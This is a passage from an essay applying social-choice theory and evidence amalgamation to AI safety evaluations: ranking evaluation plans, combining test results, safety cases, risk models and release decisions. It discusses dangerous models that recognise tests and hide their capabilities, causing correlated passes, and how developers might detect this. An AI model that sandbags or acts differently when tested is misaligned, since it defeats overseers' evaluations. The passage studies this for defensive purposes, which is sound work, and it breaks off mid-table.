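Stegenga (2015), replying to Okasha in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists often have comparable scores. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Fruitfulness is even harder to measure. Okasha's other example is Bayesian reasoning, in which scientists multiply a theory's initial probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Stegenga objects that this calculation leaves out Kuhn's values. If simplicity and scope help to set the initial probability, scientists need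 a rule for combining them, and they face Arrow's problem again. He adds that philosophers disagree about which values should count as voters.

Okasha replied that they largely agree, since he had claimed only that scores are comparable in some cases. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* is more pessimistic, arguing that escaping Arrow's result would require implausibly fine distinctions between amounts of each value, even when scientists measure different values on different kinds of scale.

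### Verdicts in words

Some of the disagreement arises because a value like "simplicity" can mean several things. Kuhn noted that Copernicus's system needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needed two, but that predicting a planet's position took as much work in either. Okasha would split simplicity into two values, which removes the ambiguity but adds another weight to decide. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue instead that the threat from Arrow's theorem disappears if one takes seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn described. Their argument defends the rationality of individual scientists but doesn't give a group a rule for settling its disagreements.

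Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, try to make the values comparable by rating them all on one verbal scale. A scientist rates each theory on each value as very high, high, satisfactory, just sufficient or insufficient, then converts these verdicts into points and adds them up. The requirements for a verdict can differ between values. High accuracy might mean matching the data to a certain number of decimal places, while high simplicity might mean having a main equation with a neat solution. But the same verdict counts equally for every value. The threshold for sufficiency depends on the project the theory is meant to serve, such as building a more efficient engine.

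This method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores, but Gaertner and Wüthrich acknowledge that it demands difficult judgements. The result can also depend on how many verdicts are available. In their example, the first theory is better on one value and the second is better on the other two. Peter has two verdicts, worth 2 points and 1 point, so the second theory wins by 5 to 4. Anna ranks the theories in the same order as Peter on every value, but she also has a verdict worth 3 points. She gives the first theory 3 points on the value where it is better and the second theory 2 points on each value where it is better, so the theories tie at 5 points each.

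In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) keeps the common grades but drops the points, since nothing justifies making "excellent" worth 10 and "very good" worth 7. He recommends Majority Judgment, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. A theory's overall grade is its median, the middle grade when its grades are in order. If two theories have the same median, the one with higher grades on either side of it wins. If neither has higher grades there, the one whose grades are closer together wins.

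In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory "good" for accuracy and consistency and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets "good" for accuracy, "bad" for consistency and "very good" for simplicity. Both theories have a median grade of "good", and Ptolemy's wins because its grades are closer together. But if simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. The method therefore still needs weights, and scientists may choose different ones, as Kuhn expected.

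The main advantage of a median is that one wrong grade often leaves it unchanged, whereas an average always changes. Ideally, raising a grade on a value that already favours the losing theory would never help that theory. Boyer-Kassem shows that no rule can guarantee this for every pair of theories and also meet his other conditions. Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets those conditions and guarantees it for polarised pairs, where the better one theory does on a value, the worse the other does.

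Groups that use medians also have to decide what to calculate first. They can work out the overall grade each scientist gives a theory and then take the median of those grades, or find the group's median on each value and then combine the medians. In one of Boyer-Kassem's examples, a group with the same grades would choose a different theory depending on which procedure it used. He prefers to start with each scientist, unless the group has clear shared definitions of the values, as reviewers for a funding agency often do.

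### Three evaluation plans and four rules

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how much a model helps beginners with dangerous biology and can afford one of three evaluations. All three meet the minimum standard of validity for this question. Reviewers grade them as follows:

| Plan | Accuracy | Robustness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trial | Excellent | Fair | Poor |
| Red teaming | Good | Poor | Good |
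| Benchmark | Fair | Good | Fair |

The trial beats red teaming on accuracy and robustness, red teaming beats the benchmark on accuracy and coverage, and the benchmark beats the trial on robustness and coverage. Ranking each pair of plans by which one wins on more criteria therefore produces a cycle, so no plan beats both of the others.

Each plan comes first on one value, second on another and third on the remaining one, so the rankings alone give no reason to prefer any plan. But calling the result a tie breaks Arrow's conditions. If a rule compares two plans without regard to any other, it must also tie the trial and red teaming in every other case where the trial leads on accuracy and robustness and red teaming leads on coverage. Likewise, it must tie red teaming and the benchmark whenever their order on each value is the same as here. Suppose the benchmark gets slightly worse and falls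 behind the trial on robustness and coverage, but keeps its order relative to red teaming on every value. Both ties still hold, so the trial and the benchmark must also be tied, although the trial is now better on all three values.

Morreau's reply helps only a little here. A plan's coverage depends largely on the risks and users it lists, so the plans could hardly have ranked differently on coverage. But a safety institute would want to use the same rule for many sets of plans, and some of those sets may produce a circle like this one.

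Four kinds of rule use more than the rankings or give the values unequal roles:

| Rule | Plan it picks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for one value | Trial for accuracy, benchmark for robustness, red teaming for coverage | No gain on the other values makes up for any loss on the first |
| Minimum of "fair" on every value | Benchmark | "Fair" is good enough, and anything lower is unacceptable |
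| Equal weights, with 4 points for excellent, 3 for good, 2 for fair and 1 for poor | None, since each gets 7 points | Each step between grades is worth the same on every value |
| Median grade | Red teaming | Grades mean the same on every value, and one very low grade need not matter |

A developer that chose its rule after seeing the grades could justify any of the three plans.

Strict priority is easy to apply but hard to defend. It makes one value a dictator in Arrow's sense, although the other values can break ties. Accuracy is the obvious value to put first, and Kuhn called it the most nearly decisive of his values. But Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Until then, a scientist who put accuracy first would still have had to decide whether to rank second consistency with the physics of the time,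 which favoured Ptolemy, or simplicity, which in one sense favoured Copernicus.

Okasha's more serious objection is that data contain errors. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point, errors included, and then predict new points badly. Evaluators can make a similar mistake. They usually judge a test's accuracy from a limited set of human labels, which may not expose a grader that merely detects apologies. An evaluator who always picked the test with the best measured accuracy, without checking its robustness, could choose the less accurate test.

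Minimum standards require less information than weights. To set one for robustness, reviewers must decide how much is enough, but they don't need to decide how much coverage they would give up for more. Gaertner and Wüthrich reject any "killer criterion" that would rule out a theory on its own, because a theory that does badly on simplicity may still be the best overall. This is reasonable for simplicity but not for consistency, because a theory that contradicts itself would get "insufficient" for consistency in their system and could still win on total points.

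It is hard to decide where to set minimum standards. If the minimum were "good", none of the three plans would pass. If it were "poor", all three would pass and the developer would need another rule to choose between them. Minimum standards can also lead the developer to reject an excellent plan that narrowly fails on one value and choose a mediocre plan that narrowly passes on all of them.

When the values are weighted, small choices can decide which plan ranks first. The trial ranks first if accuracy gets 40% of the weight and robustness and coverage get 30% each. Giving the 40% to robustness puts the benchmark first, and giving it to coverage puts red teaming first. With equal weights, the result depends on how the grades are scored. The trial ranks first if "excellent" is worth 5 points, but the benchmark does if "poor" is worth 0. Merging "excellent" and "good" into one grade puts the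 trial last. Splitting robustness into two values, one for changes of grader and one for changes of wording, would double its weight and put the benchmark first if each plan kept its robustness grade on both.

Weights are easier to justify when two values affect the same number. Suppose a test estimates how often a model gives harmful answers. Its random sampling error is typically 3 percentage points, and changing the grader typically moves the result by 4. If these errors are independent, the combined error is 5 points (√(3² + 4²)). Halving the sampling error would reduce this to about 4.3 points, while halving the grader's effect would reduce it to about 3.6. If both improvements cost the same, the developer should work on the grader. Okasha's solution requires this kind of comparison across values. Coverage is harder to include because nobody knows how much error comes from the risks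 and users the test left out.

Red teaming has the highest median grade because two of its three grades are good. Its poor grade for robustness doesn't affect the median, and an even lower one wouldn't either. This protects the result if the poor grade is a mistake, but if the grade is right, the developer has chosen a plan whose findings might change with a different team of attackers. To prevent this, the reviewers could apply minimum standards first and use medians only to choose among the plans that pass.

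### Dividing a budget

Developers often don't have to pick a single plan. Similarly, Boyer-Kassem points out that a scientist usually has to choose one theory to work on, but a teacher can cover two and a funding agency can divide its money between them. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Kuhn saw an advantage in disagreement, because any new theory may fail and a community spreads the risk if its members work on different ones.

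Combining evaluations can make up for the weaknesses of each, but splitting a budget evenly between two studies can leave both too small. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect, a trial with half as many participants has only about a 51% chance. It may be better to run one large enough trial and a cheap benchmark than to give both the same budget.

The values can still conflict over how to divide resources between methods, but this conflict may be easier to settle. Suppose a developer has ten months of staff time to divide between a trial and red teaming. Accuracy is best with eight months on the trial, robustness with six and coverage with three, and each gets steadily worse as the split moves away from its best point. Each value's ranking of the splits then has a single peak, so majority comparison can identify a winner. Six months on the trial wins because it is better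 than any smaller number for accuracy and robustness, and better than any larger number for robustness and coverage. This method still counts the three values equally. If the developer adds a benchmark as a third method, the possible splits no longer lie along one line, and majority comparison can again go in circles.

### Orderings that hold for any purpose

If one plan is better than another on all three values and costs no more, evaluators should prefer it whatever their purpose. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* uses the same principle to explain how scientists with different priorities can agree. Newton's physics was better than Descartes's on every value, so scientists didn't need to agree on which value mattered most. Such clear cases are probably rarer among evaluations that cost the same.

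Whatever the purpose of an evaluation, a method must be valid to be considered at all. It must also have some accuracy, since broad coverage cannot make up for a grader that does no better than chance. But how much accuracy is enough depends on the purpose, and there is no general argument for ranking accuracy, robustness and coverage in a fixed order once all three meet their minimum levels.

A developer comparing this month's model with last month's has good reason to put robustness first. An error that adds the same amount to both results doesn't affect the difference between them, but a change of grader between the two tests could look like a change in the model. A developer estimating how many harmful answers a model will give in a million requests needs accuracy more, because a constant error would not cancel out. Before a release, when the aim is to find dangers that nobody has noticed,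 coverage should usually come first. Red teaming's poor robustness matters less here, because one working attack is enough to show that a danger exists.

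## Combining different kinds of evidence for one safety claim

Before releasing a model, developers often want to argue that it does not pose a particular danger, for example that it cannot help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. As evidence, they might cite low benchmark scores, a red team that found nothing, and a human trial that showed no clear uplift. This section discusses how to judge how far such evidence, taken together, supports a single claim, which is a different task from ranking models or tests.

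### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model lacks a certain dangerous capability. In an invented example, 95% of models without the capability pass a test, but so do 19% of models with it. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.19 = 5 in favour of the hypothesis. A fail is stronger evidence against it, because 81% of models with the capability fail and only 5% of those without it do, a ratio of 0.81/0.05 = 16.2 against the hypothesis.

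Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If evaluators start with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the odds of safety are 9 to 1. A pass raises them to 45 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 46 chance, or 2.2%, that the model is dangerous.

The starting probability, called the prior, is often the most disputed number. The statistician David Cox held that scientists who advise a government should sometimes leave out prior information because people's opinions on public policy conflict so strongly. Gelman and O'Rourke (2024), in *Statistics as a social activity*, reply that scientists often cannot do without it. Estimating past temperatures from tree rings, for example, requires some knowledge of how trees grow. Evaluators can avoid part of this dispute by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting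 readers apply it to their own priors. Someone who started at 50% would end at 16.7% after the same pass.

### Three passes with one blind spot

Suppose the model passes three tests, each with the error rates above. If the tests are independent, meaning that a dangerous model that passes one is no more likely to pass the others, evaluators can multiply the likelihood ratios. Three passes then favour safety by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from a prior of 10% to 0.09%.

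But suppose that 15% of dangerous models pass all three tests for one shared reason, such as noticing that they are in a test. Dangerous models still pass each test 19% of the time overall, so an evaluator who checked the tests one by one would see nothing wrong. The other 85% of dangerous models must then pass each test about 4.7% of the time, because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.047 ≈ 0.19. The chance that a dangerous model passes all three is

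0.15 + 0.85 × 0.047³ ≈ 0.1501

For a safe model it is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. The chance of danger is now 1.9%, more than 20 times as high as under independence, although the model's results and each test's error rates are the same.

| Share of dangerous models that pass all three tests for a shared reason | Likelihood ratio for three passes | Chance of danger, from a 10% prior |
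|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 54 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 16 | 0.7% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 1.9% |
| 19% | 4.5 | 2.4% |

Even a 1% share cuts the ratio by more than half. At 19%, where the tests' mistakes all coincide, three passes are weaker evidence than one, because safe models sometimes fail a test by accident and a dangerous model with the shared trick never fails. An unbroken run of passes is therefore slightly suspicious. This effect already appears at 15%, where two passes leave a 1.8% chance that the model is dangerous and a third raises it to 1.9%.

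More tests of the same kind cannot solve this. If 15% of dangerous models would pass every test of this kind, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, however many tests a model passes. A fourth test that the shared reason does not affect would help much more. With the same error rates as the others, it would multiply the ratio by 5 and lower the chance of danger to 0.4%.

The statistician R. A. Fisher wrote that to combine independent sets of data, one only has to add their log-likelihoods, which is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios. Gelman and O'Rourke object that this is correct only if nobody questions the assumptions about how the data arose, and that checking those assumptions requires the raw data from every study. Outsiders checking safety tests would likewise need to see which models passed which tests, because a table of pass rates for each test would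 be identical whether or not models passed different tests for a shared reason.

### What makes tests fail together

The most worrying shared cause is models' growing ability to recognise tests, because it can affect methods that otherwise have little in common. The 15% in the example is the share of dangerous models that would recognise every test in the set and hide the capability each time. The rate at which models remark that they are in a test doesn't measure this, because a harmless model may make such a remark and a dangerous one may notice the test without mentioning it.

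A shared grader is a more ordinary cause of shared errors. Three benchmarks can have completely different questions but use the same language model to grade the answers. If that grader favours answers that begin with an apology, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, a model that apologises and then complies could pass all three.

Shared training data can have a similar effect. If a developer trained its model to refuse the published questions of several benchmarks, the model would pass all of them even if it still answered reworded versions of the same requests. A grader trained on much the same text as the model may also overlook the model's mistakes.

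Developers can create another shared cause by testing version after version and releasing one that passes. If a dangerous version has a 19% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 0.7% chance of passing all three (0.19³). If the developer tries 20 dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes all three is about 13% (1 − 0.993^20). This is only a rough guide, because it treats the versions as independent and real versions of a model resemble each other. Still, a pass by the twentieth version is much weaker evidence than a pass by the first, unless the developer can show that it fixed the underlying problem in between.

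Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report released with the model. It helps to ask whether a system card would look different if the model were dangerous and good at deception. If it wouldn't, the likelihood ratio for the whole card is close to 1, however many tests it describes.

Some tests would probably give different results for a model that hides a dangerous ability than for one that lacks it. A deceptive model might hide its abilities well by the end of training, but earlier, less capable versions would be more likely to reveal them, so testing those versions is useful. Developers can also train a copy of the model hard on the dangerous task. If the copy still fails, deliberate underperformance becomes a less convincing explanation, although a sufficiently capable model might resist the training too.

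### When varied evidence is stronger

Scientists commonly assume that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger, in *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*, describe mathematical models that test it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled a scientist who tests the consequences of a hypothesis with instruments that may be unreliable. In each of their three scenarios, less varied evidence supported the hypothesis more strongly under some reasonable starting probabilities. The thesis also failed in many of Claveau and Grenier's later models, which used a more realistic account of unreliability and allowed sources to be partly dependent. Heesen and colleagues used voting theory instead and found that evidence from diverse methods was stronger.

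It may seem odd that repeating one test could ever be better than using two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has only a 20% chance of working. A working test passes every safe model and fails every dangerous one. A broken test gives results at random, with a pass 20% of the time. If a model passes the same test twice, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25

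If it passes two separate tests of this kind once each, the ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² / (0.8 × 0.2)² ≈ 5.1

A broken test rarely gives two passes in a row, so a second pass suggests that the test works and makes the first pass more credible.

Broken safety tests usually err toward passing the model. This can happen because of a poor scaffold, a lenient grader or a model that hides its abilities. If a broken test gives a pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 for two passes on the same test and 1.6 for one pass on each of two different tests. Variety is better in this case, although both ratios are too low to be much use. The thesis does have exceptions, but they give developers little reason to repeat one test when a fault in it would tend to produce a pass.

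### Stegenga's theorem and Lehtinen's reply

All of these calculations need figures such as the 19%, but measuring them would require a collection of models known to be dangerous, which nobody has. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, argues that scientists can often tell that some evidence supports one hypothesis more than another, but not how much more. He therefore considers rules that use only rankings. Each kind of evidence gives a ranking of the hypotheses by how strongly it supports them, and the rule combines these into an overall ranking.

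Stegenga proves that a version of Arrow's theorem applies to rules for combining evidence, with kinds of evidence in place of voters. When there are at least two kinds of evidence and at least three hypotheses, no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

The theorem does not apply when evaluators are deciding only whether a model has a capability, because there are just two hypotheses. But evaluators often have three explanations for a low score: the model lacks the capability, refused to use it, or hid it. Benchmark scores, transcripts and inspection of the model's internals could easily support three different rankings of these explanations.

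Stegenga doesn't regard his conditions as strict laws of reason. Unanimity, for example, has exceptions. In one he describes, two doctors each tell a hospital's chief of medicine that they are giving the same patient a helpful drug. Either report alone is a reason to expect the patient to live. But the chief knows the two drugs are lethal together, so both reports together are a reason to expect the patient to die.

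Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that kinds of evidence are not like voters. Voters have a right to equal treatment, but scientists can give more weight to evidence that is more reliable or relevant. In fact they have already started to do so when they decide which evidence to include. He gives an example with three sources and three hypotheses, which each source scores by how well its evidence supports them:

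| Hypothesis | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

X ranks above Y on two sources, Y above Z on two, and Z above X on two, so the rankings alone form a cycle. The scores favour Y if the sources are equally reliable. If scientists learn that the third source is far more reliable than the others, Z wins by a wide margin. A rule that used only rankings would discard this information.

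If scientists know nothing about how the sources compare, Lehtinen advises them to find out before combining them. Scientists can go back to the evidence as often as they like, whereas election organisers can't keep asking people to vote again.

Lehtinen is right that evaluators usually know something about reliability and should use it. But numerical weights are as hard to justify as likelihood ratios. Gelman and O'Rourke warn that weighting studies by their apparent quality can be disastrous, and that an analyst with enough freedom can dictate the conclusion. Adding up weighted scores also doesn't correct for shared causes. Three tests with the same blind spot would get three weights, although together they deserve little more weight than one. Lehtinen's safer advice is that scientists should usually avoid mechanical formulas and look closely at how each piece of evidence was produced.

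### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that connects the evidence to a claim, which makes this kind of close inspection easier. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on such an argument using Assurance 2.0, a method described by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of it. They estimate probabilities only if the argument survives both steps.

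The researchers applied the method to part of a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. To support this claim, the developer must show that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, that staff would revise the safety case quickly, and that the emergency shutdown procedure works. A successful test supports the claim that the procedure works, and evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure is a defeater for that claim.

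The analysed part of the safety case had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. This can be calculated by adding the doubts, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%, or by multiplying the confidences, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If the developer were only 95% confident in each component, multiplying would give about 70% for the conclusion. A complete safety case has many more components, so the developer would need even more confidence in each.

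When an argument needs every claim to be true, and shared causes make the claims tend to be true or false together, multiplying the confidence in each claim makes the overall confidence too low. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on the overall confidence, however the claims are related. Shared causes have the opposite effect when several results support the same claim, as in the three-test example, because assuming that the results are independent then makes the confidence too high. A reviewer therefore has to know whether the argument needs all of its parts or uses some as backup for others.

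Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. They use a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E2, adds to a first piece, E1, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is also true. In the three-test example, a second pass multiplies the probability of safety by 1.018 if the tests are independent, but by only 1.003 if 15% of dangerous models have the shared trick.

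Someone still has to estimate the probability of each component. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models play a panel of experts in a version of the Delphi method. In this method, experts revise their estimates after seeing those of the rest of the panel. Other people can then repeat the exercise exactly. But if one language model plays all the experts, their estimates all come from the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

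Many specialists doubt that such confidence figures mean much. In an earlier study, researchers interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases, and 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, while only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend them only for comparing arguments or finding the weakest part of one. That is sensible, because nobody could check whether a developer's confidence in its shutdown procedure should be 99.3% or 98%, but the calculation does show how quickly small doubts add up.

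### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to estimate harm directly, rather than confidence in a safety case's argument. For a given kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much a language model would change them.

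The experts answer questions tied to a benchmark, such as how likely it is that a criminal group could develop a certain kind of malware with a model that can solve a given coding task but none harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, then revises these after a discussion. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that links benchmark performance to the chance of success. To combine the estimates, the researchers repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and calculate the damage each time. They can then estimate, for example, the probability that AI-assisted attacks cause more than a certain amount of damage in a year.

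A risk model of this kind can capture combinations that separate tests would miss. Murray and colleagues point out that one capability may be of little concern until a model also has another, much like the two drugs in Stegenga's example.

It can also include shared causes explicitly. The researchers use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. In an invented example, an attack has two steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 50% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 30%, so multiplying the averages gives a 9% chance of completing both. The correct figure is 13%, the average of 25% for skilled attackers and 1% for the others. Adding the attacker's skill to the diagram as a cause of both steps gives 13%.

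Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some connections between quantities to keep the calculations manageable. For instance, more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to work, but the model does not include this link. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 100 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success, or 300 who each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is then 15.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only 11.

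The greater limitation is that the method so far uses only one kind of test evidence. The researchers used only benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI, because these are cheap and evaluators can run them on many models. Experts then have to judge what performance on a benchmark task implies about a real attack. In principle, the method could also include red teaming, uplift trials and incident reports.

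To check that judgement, the researchers falsified three of twelve probability estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was very small, and noticing large planted errors is easier than judging whether an honest estimate is right. Eliciting estimates for one risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers tried language models with five invented expert profiles as well, which again raises the problem of shared training data.

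### Belief, plausibility and Zadeh's paradox

A single probability can hide how little evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief (Lohn, 2026), recommends reporting two more numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Their belief that a roll will give a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance.

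In Lohn's terms, two experts who both give a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe may mean quite different things. One may have 25% of the evidence pointing towards catastrophe and 75% against. The other may have 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. Plausibility, which counts everything except the evidence against, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

An evaluator who considers a safety test 80% trustworthy could assign 80% to the claim that a passing model lacks the tested capability and 20% to ignorance. Belief in the claim is then 80% and its plausibility is 100%, because an untrustworthy test gives no evidence that the model is dangerous. After three passes on independent tests of this kind, belief rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If the same fault would make all three tests untrustworthy, belief stays at 80%. This method therefore depends on independence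 as much as Bayes' rule does. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average, for combining the judgments of experts who have assessed the same evidence.

When sources disagree, the combined result depends on how the evaluator treats the conflict. Dempster's rule discards contradictory combinations and scales up the weights of the rest until they total 100%. Yager's rule counts the weight of the contradictions as ignorance. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which has a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict.

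| Diagnosis | Dempster's rule: belief | Dempster's rule: plausibility | Yager's rule: belief | Yager's rule: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Meningitis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.99% |
| Concussion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.99% |

Suppose two doctors prefer different diagnoses, each completely rules out the other's, and both consider a third very unlikely. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the third diagnosis certain. Multiplying their probabilities under Bayes' rule, with equal priors, gives the same result. Something similar could happen with an AI model. A red team might be 99% sure that the model lacks a capability, while researchers who inspect its internals are 99% sure that it is hiding the capability. If both give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the model merely refused, a developer who combined their findings with Dempster's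 rule would be certain that it refused.

Allowing for a modest amount of error removes most of the absurdity. If an evaluator treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, and 1% for a tumour. The paradox depends on trusting both sources completely, and evaluators should not trust any safety test that much.

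Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied answers and that none is always best. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use belief and plausibility mainly to report how much evidence there is, and to be cautious about using them to settle a conflict. Yager's rule at least makes a severe conflict visible, since every diagnosis in Zadeh's example remains plausible and none has much support. Evaluators who get such a result should check whether the two sources measured the same thing under the same conditions.

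## From combined evidence to a decision about a model

Two people can accept the same evidence, agree there is a 1.9% chance that a model is dangerous, and still disagree about whether to release it. More testing may change that estimate, but it can't determine how much risk they should accept.

### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the same problem arises throughout science:

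1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job.

A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

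The direction of the mistake also matters. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas points out that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that accepting and rejecting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence may be strong enough to justify vaccinating monkeys but not children, so no single verdict would suit both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and leave the decision to people who know what depends on it. On this view, AI evaluators would report the 1.9% and someone else would decide whether to release the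 model.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so still makes an ethical judgement. This is not very convincing, because people can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it, as gamblers do.

Douglas's better reply is that scientists make uncertain choices long before they calculate a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats the chemical dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while not counting them as cancer risks people's health. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s contributed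 to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

AI evaluators face the same choice when they grade answers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 20 are borderline. The rate of harmful answers is 1% or 3%, depending on whether the evaluators count the borderline ones as harmful. They can report both figures, but an evaluation involves many such choices. Douglas points out that scientists often can't estimate how much each one affects the result.

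Jeffrey is right that evaluators have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. But they can't keep such judgements out of their own work, so they need to know what decision their results will inform, and should say which kind of mistake their choices make more likely. Lusk and Elliott propose including the purpose in the hypothesis, replacing "these buckles are not defective" with separate claims about whether the evidence is good enough to use the buckles on trousers or on seat belts. Similarly, the evidence could be enough to justify giving a model to vetted security researchers but not to justify publishing its parameters.

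### A limit on the chance of danger

Jeffrey used a standard method for making decisions under uncertainty. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. Applying this method to a model gives a limit on the acceptable chance of danger.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the loss from withholding a safe model, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. A correct decision has zero loss.

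| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | L | p × L |
| Withhold | C | 0 | (1 − p) × C |

Withholding is better if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the limit is 1%. In the earlier example of a model that passed three tests, the chance of danger was 0.09% if the tests were independent and 1.9% if some dangerous models could pass them all for a shared reason. The developer should therefore release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second, although the test results are identical.

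The formula also means that a developer should withhold a model when L/C is greater than the odds that the model is safe. Those odds are 1,125 to 1 if the tests are independent and about 51 to 1 if they share the blind spot. The disagreement about independence therefore affects the decision only when L is between about 51 and 1,125 times C. The developer should release the model if L is below that range and withhold it if L is above it, whether or not the tests are independent.

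Developers can also delay the decision and run another test. At 1.9%, the best immediate choice is to withhold the model, with an expected loss of 0.98C. If the developer first runs a fourth test that has the same error rates but not the shared blind spot, and releases the model only if it passes, the expected loss falls to about 0.41C. The test is therefore worth running if its expense and the loss from the delay total less than 0.57C.

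Restricted release is another option. Suppose that giving the model only to vetted users would sacrifice 20% of C if the model is safe and prevent 90% of L if it is dangerous. With L still 99 times C, the best choice is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice |
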